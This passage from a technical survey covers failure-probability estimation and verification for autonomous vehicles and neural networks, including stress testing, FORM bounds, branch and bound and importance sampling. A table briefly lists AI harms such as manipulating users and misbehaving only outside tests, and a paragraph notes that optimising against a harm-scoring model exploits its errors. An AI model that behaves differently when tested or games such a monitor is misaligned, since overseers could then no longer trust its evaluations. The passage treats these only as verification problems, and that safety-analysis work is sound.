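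All of these systems are fairly simple. In July 2026 Warner and colleagues reported the first use of AST and DiFS on a commercial driving system, for a truck in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of it. Crude Monte Carlo found no collision in 2,000 runs, which only rules out failure probabilities above roughly 0.15%. A standard academic driver model crashed in 40% of runs under the same kind of test. After training, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents each. DiFS caused a collision in 3.1% of 300 runs, at 52 cents each.

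AST looks far better by this count, but its collisions were much less likely to occur in reality. The average log-density of their noise was −2,870, against −1,491 for DiFS, which, taken literally, is a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in density. Part of the difference may come from the length of the runs, since the log-density is summed only up to the collision. Even so, AST is meant to find the most likely failure and evidently did not. Warner and colleagues classified four of the nine DiFS collisions as physically unavoidable and five as errors of the driving software. Those five plausible errors are probably more useful to the engineers than hundreds of far-fetched ones. The study does not give a failure probability.

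Warner and colleagues assumed normally distributed noise for the truck's sensors rather than measuring it. They treated this noise as an upper limit, reasoning that a sensor that meets its specification will do no worse. This holds for the size of individual errors but not for errors that persist. The failures in these studies tend to come from persistent errors in one direction, as in the gap example. The truck collisions needed a leftward bias in the perceived position, and the lander drifted off its pad because of constant offsets in its measurements. Such a bias is extremely rare under independent noise, but one badly calibrated sensor can produce it for a whole journey. If one vehicle in 1,000 had a constant bias of −0.4 in the gap example, half of those vehicles would collide, and the failure probability would be about 16 times the original estimate.

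### Harms without a noise distribution or a margin

These methods suit vehicles and aircraft because engineers can measure sensor errors and distances. For many of the harms that worry AI researchers, at least one of these measurements is unavailable.

| Harm | Random inputs with a credible density | Continuous margin |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision | Sensor errors, if measured over time | Smallest distance |
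| Power cut on an AI-controlled grid | Errors in forecasts of demand and wind | Distance from frequency limits |
| Break-in through AI-written software | None, because an attacker chooses the input | None obvious |
| Manipulation of a user | No accepted model of the user | No agreed measure |
| Misbehaviour only outside tests | Unknown, because deployment differs from the test | Depends on the act |

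In an AI agent built on a language model, the randomness in word choice has an exactly known density, and a programmer can pass it in as explicit noise. But the words change in jumps as the noise varies, so the gradient with respect to the noise is zero almost everywhere. The behavior of the people and websites that the agent deals with has no known density.

An analyst could use another AI model's score of how harmful an outcome is as the margin, but the search would then also exploit that model's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop tracking it once something optimises against the measure. They also call harm a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases, and no formula settles those disagreements.

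Where people are involved, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in the set. An analyst can combine this with a design-point method by assuming the worst behaviour in the set and calculating the failure probability over the remaining noise. In the gap example, suppose the driver ahead may brake at any time and reduce the final gap by up to 4 m. The worst case leaves 16 m, so β = 3.2 and p ≈ 0.07%. If the set allows a reduction of up to 8 m, β = 2.4 and p ≈ 0.8%. The choice of set matters more than the noise here, and it has to be based on knowledge of how people drive.

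## What can be proved from a design-point result

FORM, SORM and importance sampling give estimates that can be higher or lower than the true failure probability. Someone approving a system usually wants an upper bound, which the failure probability provably does not exceed. Turning an estimate into a bound requires information about every part of the input space where failures could occur, but a design-point search evaluates only a few points.

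### When FORM gives a bound

If the whole failure region lies inside the FORM half-space, α·u ≥ β, then Φ(−β) is an upper bound on p. Every convex failure region meets this condition. If a convex failure region had a point on the origin's side of the plane, it would also contain the line segment from u\* to that point. Points on the segment near u\* would then be closer to the origin than u\*, which is impossible because u\* is the closest failure point to the origin. When the failure region extends outside the half-space, Φ(−β) may still exceed p, but nothing at the design point guarantees it.

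If the safe region is convex, FORM gives a lower bound instead, because the half-space then contains only failures. In the running example, the safe region under the parabola is convex, so the two-point FORM value of 2.82×10⁻³ is a proven lower bound on the true probability of 3.02×10⁻³.

A local search cannot establish either kind of convexity. Suppose the system in the running example also failed wherever u₂ is below −1, with g unchanged elsewhere. An HLRF search from the origin would evaluate the same points as before and return the same β of 2.906, although the failure probability would be about 16%.

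### Proving that a ball is safe

A *verifier* is a program that proves a property for every input in a region. If one proves that no failure lies within distance R of the origin, every failure is outside that ball, so with d inputs

p ≤ P(‖u‖ ≥ R) = P(χ²_d ≥ R²)

where χ²_d is the chi-squared variable for d inputs. The mixed-integer search for dominating points can supply such a proof for a small neural network.

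In the running example, R can be at most 2.906, which gives an upper bound of 0.0147, nearly five times the true probability. This is the best bound obtainable from R alone, because the system might fail everywhere outside the ball.

The bound gets much weaker as the number of inputs grows. Proving p ≤ 10⁻⁶ requires a verified safe radius of 5.3 with two inputs, 6.8 with ten, 13.5 with 100 and 35 with 1,000. If the boundary is flat and 13.5 from the origin, the failure probability is about 8×10⁻⁴². For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values and noise of σ = 0.1, the safe radius would have to be 5.9 on the pixel scale. An adversarial example at distance 0.5 rules out a radius that large, even though a flat boundary at that distance would give β = 5 and a failure probability of 3×10⁻⁷.

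The direction of the design point can help here. Suppose a system has 100 inputs and FORM finds β = 5. A safe ball of radius 5 proves practically nothing, because almost every sample lies outside it. But the analyst can ask the verifier to prove that all failures within distance 14 of the origin satisfy α·u ≥ 4.9. If the proof succeeds, then

p ≤ Φ(−4.9) + P(‖u‖ ≥ 14) ≈ 5×10⁻⁷

which is less than twice the FORM estimate. The verifier has to check a far larger region than the small ball, however, and may not finish.

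### Enclosing a network's failures in a half-space

For neural networks, *linear relaxation* can construct an enclosing half-space directly. If the input t of a unit y = max(0, t) lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the output lies between two straight lines:

kt ≤ y ≤ h(t − l)/(h − l), for any k between 0 and 1

Substituting such lines for every unit, layer by layer, produces a linear function that is never larger than the margin g in some region D around the origin:

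g(u) ≥ c + b·u for all u in D

Every failure in D therefore satisfies b·u ≤ −c. If c is positive, this half-space is c/‖b‖ from the origin, and

p ≤ Φ(−c/‖b‖) + P(u lies outside D)

The first term is the FORM formula applied to the linear function. It is a valid bound here because that function lies below g throughout D, whereas the tangent plane at a design point need not lie below g.

The same approach gives an upper bound of 0.031 for the running example, ten times the true probability. Between u₁ = −2.3 and 2.3, a straight chord lies below the curved part of g, so g ≥ 2.35 + 0.1u₁ − u₂. The half-space where the right-hand side is at most zero contributes 0.0097 to the bound, and the region beyond ±2.3 contributes 0.0214. A wider interval would reduce the second term but make the chord a looser bound on g.

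*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied linear relaxation to image classifiers. It looked for the largest range of random pixel noise for which the probability that a given wrong label overtakes the right one is provably at most 10⁻⁴. For a network with three layers of 1,024 units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the range was 0.035, compared with 0.024 for a worst-case guarantee, which covers every possible change of a given size. For a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units, the range was 16% larger than the worst-case one. The calculation ran on a laptop and took little longer than the worst-case calculation.

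The gain comes about because random noise is unlikely to push every pixel in the harmful direction. If all 784 pixels of a digit have equal influence, the worst-case change in a linear margin is 6.5 times the limit that noise stays within with probability 99.99%. The provable range grows by far less than this factor, probably because the relaxation loosens as the range widens.

The lines hold only inside D, but normal noise has no largest value and can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues used a three-sigma rule, setting the standard deviation of each pixel's noise to at most a third of the range. A single pixel stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, but 784 independent pixels all do so only 12% of the time. A sound bound must add the remaining 88%, which makes it useless. The range would have to be 6.1 standard deviations to keep the added probability below 10⁻⁶.

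*Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) uses CROWN, a standard linear relaxation algorithm, without a fixed region. It gives each intermediate bound a safety band of 4.47 standard deviations. The probabilities that each band fails add up to 0.025 over 3,200 units, and the paper allows another 0.025 for the final linear function. Reducing the total from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ would require bands of about 6.4 standard deviations, which would loosen the relaxation. The reported certificates use a sharper version that counts only the bands the final bound relies on.

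### Splitting the problem into parts

*Branch and bound* tightens a relaxation by dividing the problem. In the running example, the analyst can cut the range from u₁ = −4 to 4 into eight strips of width 1 and draw a separate chord in each. If the analyst counts everything outside the strips as failure, the upper bound falls from 0.031 to 3.3×10⁻³. Together with the lower bound from the two design points, this proves that p is between 2.8×10⁻³ and 3.3×10⁻³.

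Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, automated this for networks by splitting the input space into boxes. For each box, the algorithm uses a relaxation to try to prove that every input is safe or that every input fails. If it can prove neither, it splits the box further, taking the most probable boxes first. The total probability of the boxes proven to fail is a lower bound on p, and the total probability of all boxes not proven safe is an upper bound. Apart from rounding errors, both bounds hold with certainty whenever the algorithm stops.

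The algorithm was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for crewless aircraft, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. For one network, it proved after ten seconds that between 0.17% and 2.92% of inputs violate a safety rule. After an hour, the range was 1.12% to 1.75%. Another program needed almost nine hours to compute the exact value, 1.43%.

Progress is slow because the undecided boxes lie along the failure boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the input space. With d inputs, halving the boxes' width therefore takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, or 16 times as many for five inputs. The published times fit this well, since 360 times as much computation narrowed the gap by a factor of 4.4, and 4.4⁴ is about 370. With 100 inputs, halving the gap would take about 2⁹⁹ times as many boxes.

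In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the cuts with regression trees fitted to samples near the boundary. With normally distributed inputs, their bounds for nine ACAS Xu networks were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds, while basic branch and bound had not finished after two hours. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the bounds were 8 to 65 points apart. They acknowledge that the method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case. These gaps are too wide to distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻³.

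In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) split on the network's units instead of its inputs. One branch assumes that a unit's weighted sum is negative and the other that it is not, so the unit is exactly linear in both. They asked whether a network meets its specification with probability at least 95% under small normal noise. The table shows how often each method answered within 120 seconds and uses the better of their two versions.

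| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 1,024 | 784 | 20% | 10% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 hidden layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting on units works better with many inputs. But Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each branch by random sampling, so their answers hold with a confidence level, usually above 99.99%, and are not strict proofs. A threshold of 95% is also far below the 99.9999% required for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and at that level the sampling inside each branch would itself become a rare-event problem.

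Proofs about failure probabilities are even harder to obtain for large language models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that work on certifying transformers has focused on adversarial robustness, and calls adapting importance sampling and similar methods to these models an open challenge.

### Bounds from samples

When no verifier can handle the system, an analyst can accept a bound that holds with, say, 95% confidence. The usual confidence interval for importance sampling does not guarantee its stated confidence, because the sample variance does not reflect failure modes that the samples miss. A rigorous interval requires a limit on the importance weights that is known before sampling.

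*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) gives an estimator an "efficiency certificate" if the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy and confidence grows roughly in proportion to log(1/p). The certificate requires a bound on the importance weights over the whole failure region. A dominating set provides this bound only if the analyst can prove that the set is complete.

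A *defensive mixture*, like the one for the two-sided problem, needs no knowledge of the failure region. If a share a of the samples comes from the original density f and the rest from the proposal q, the weight has a simple limit, as *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) shows:

f/(af + (1 − a)q) ≤ f/(af) = 1/a

A good proposal loses little efficiency. For a flat boundary at β = 5, a 10% share raises the number of samples needed for a 10% error from 570 to at most about 640. The relative loss can be much larger if q is close to ideal, and *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) describes control variates that limit it. For learned proposals, *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives an error bound with one term that decreases with the share a and another that increases with it,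 so the best share gets smaller as the proposal improves.

With every weight between 0 and 1/a, a standard concentration inequality (the multiplicative Chernoff bound) applies. With 95% confidence,

p ≤ (√(p̂ + L/2) + √(L/2))², where L = 3/(aN)

The formula requires that the samples be independent, that the analyst fix the proposal before drawing them, and that the analyst use the ordinary estimator, which divides by N. Some analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead, but *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (2016) points out that this biases the estimate and rules out standard concentration inequalities.

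The resulting bounds are loose. If 10,000 samples with a = 0.1 give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, the formula guarantees only that p is below 0.6%, about 6,000 times the estimate. Lowering the bound to 2×10⁻⁶ would take 120 million samples, compared with 12 million for crude Monte Carlo (the case a = 1).

### The cost of ruling out an unseen mode

The bound is this loose because it has to allow for failures that the samples have missed. Suppose a separate failure mode has probability m under the original distribution, and the proposal q practically never reaches it. A draw from the defensive mixture lands in this mode with probability am, so N draws all miss it with probability (1 − am)^N. For this to be at most 5%,

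N ≈ 3/(am)

With a = 0.1 and m = 10⁻⁶, that is 30 million draws. Crude Monte Carlo needs only three million, because the other 27 million are drawn around the design point and give no information about failures elsewhere. Sampling near u\* therefore reduces the number of draws needed to measure the known mode, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones.

If a verifier has proved that a ball of radius R is safe, the analyst can draw the defensive samples only from outside it, and the required number is multiplied by P(‖u‖ ≥ R). For two inputs and R = 4, this reduces 30 million draws to about 10,000, but the saving again shrinks quickly with more inputs.

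### When the model differs from reality

All these bounds concern the probability of failure in a model. The *total variation distance* δ between the model and reality is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Failure is one such event, so

real failure probability ≤ p + δ

This cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the whole difference may consist of failures that the model lacks. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned classifier to judge sampled histories and similarly adds the classifier's error to the sampling error. In one of its examples the total error is five percentage points, which is much larger than the probability of a rare failure.

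A bound of 10⁻⁶ means little unless δ is also around 10⁻⁶. Errors can accumulate over a simulation, so with 100 time steps each step may have to be accurate to 10⁻⁸. Such accuracy is hard to establish from data. If reality matches the model except for an accident in one run out of a million, an engineer needs three million real runs for a 95% chance of seeing that accident at least once, and with that many runs the engineer could bound the failure rate without a model.

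Total variation also exaggerates the effect of many ordinary errors. In the vehicle example, the unmodelled drift of 0.02 m per step shifts each of the 100 shocks by 0.04, so the input vector moves a distance of 0.4. The total variation distance is 0.16, and the bound on the collision probability is about 16%, although the true value for the last step is 1.6×10⁻⁴.

Knowing what kind of error to expect gives a far better bound. If reality differs from the model only by a shift of the standard normal inputs of length at most s, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics implies that

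real failure probability ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s)

for a failure region of any shape. With s = 0.4 this gives exactly 1.6×10⁻⁴ for the vehicles. A constant drift is also easy to measure. A hundred recorded runs contain 10,000 shocks, enough to limit s to about 0.2 and the collision probability to 7×10⁻⁵. But the engineer has to justify the assumption that nothing else is wrong. A brake fault that occurs in one run out of 1,000 would violate it, and there is a 90% chance that none of those hundred runs would contain one.
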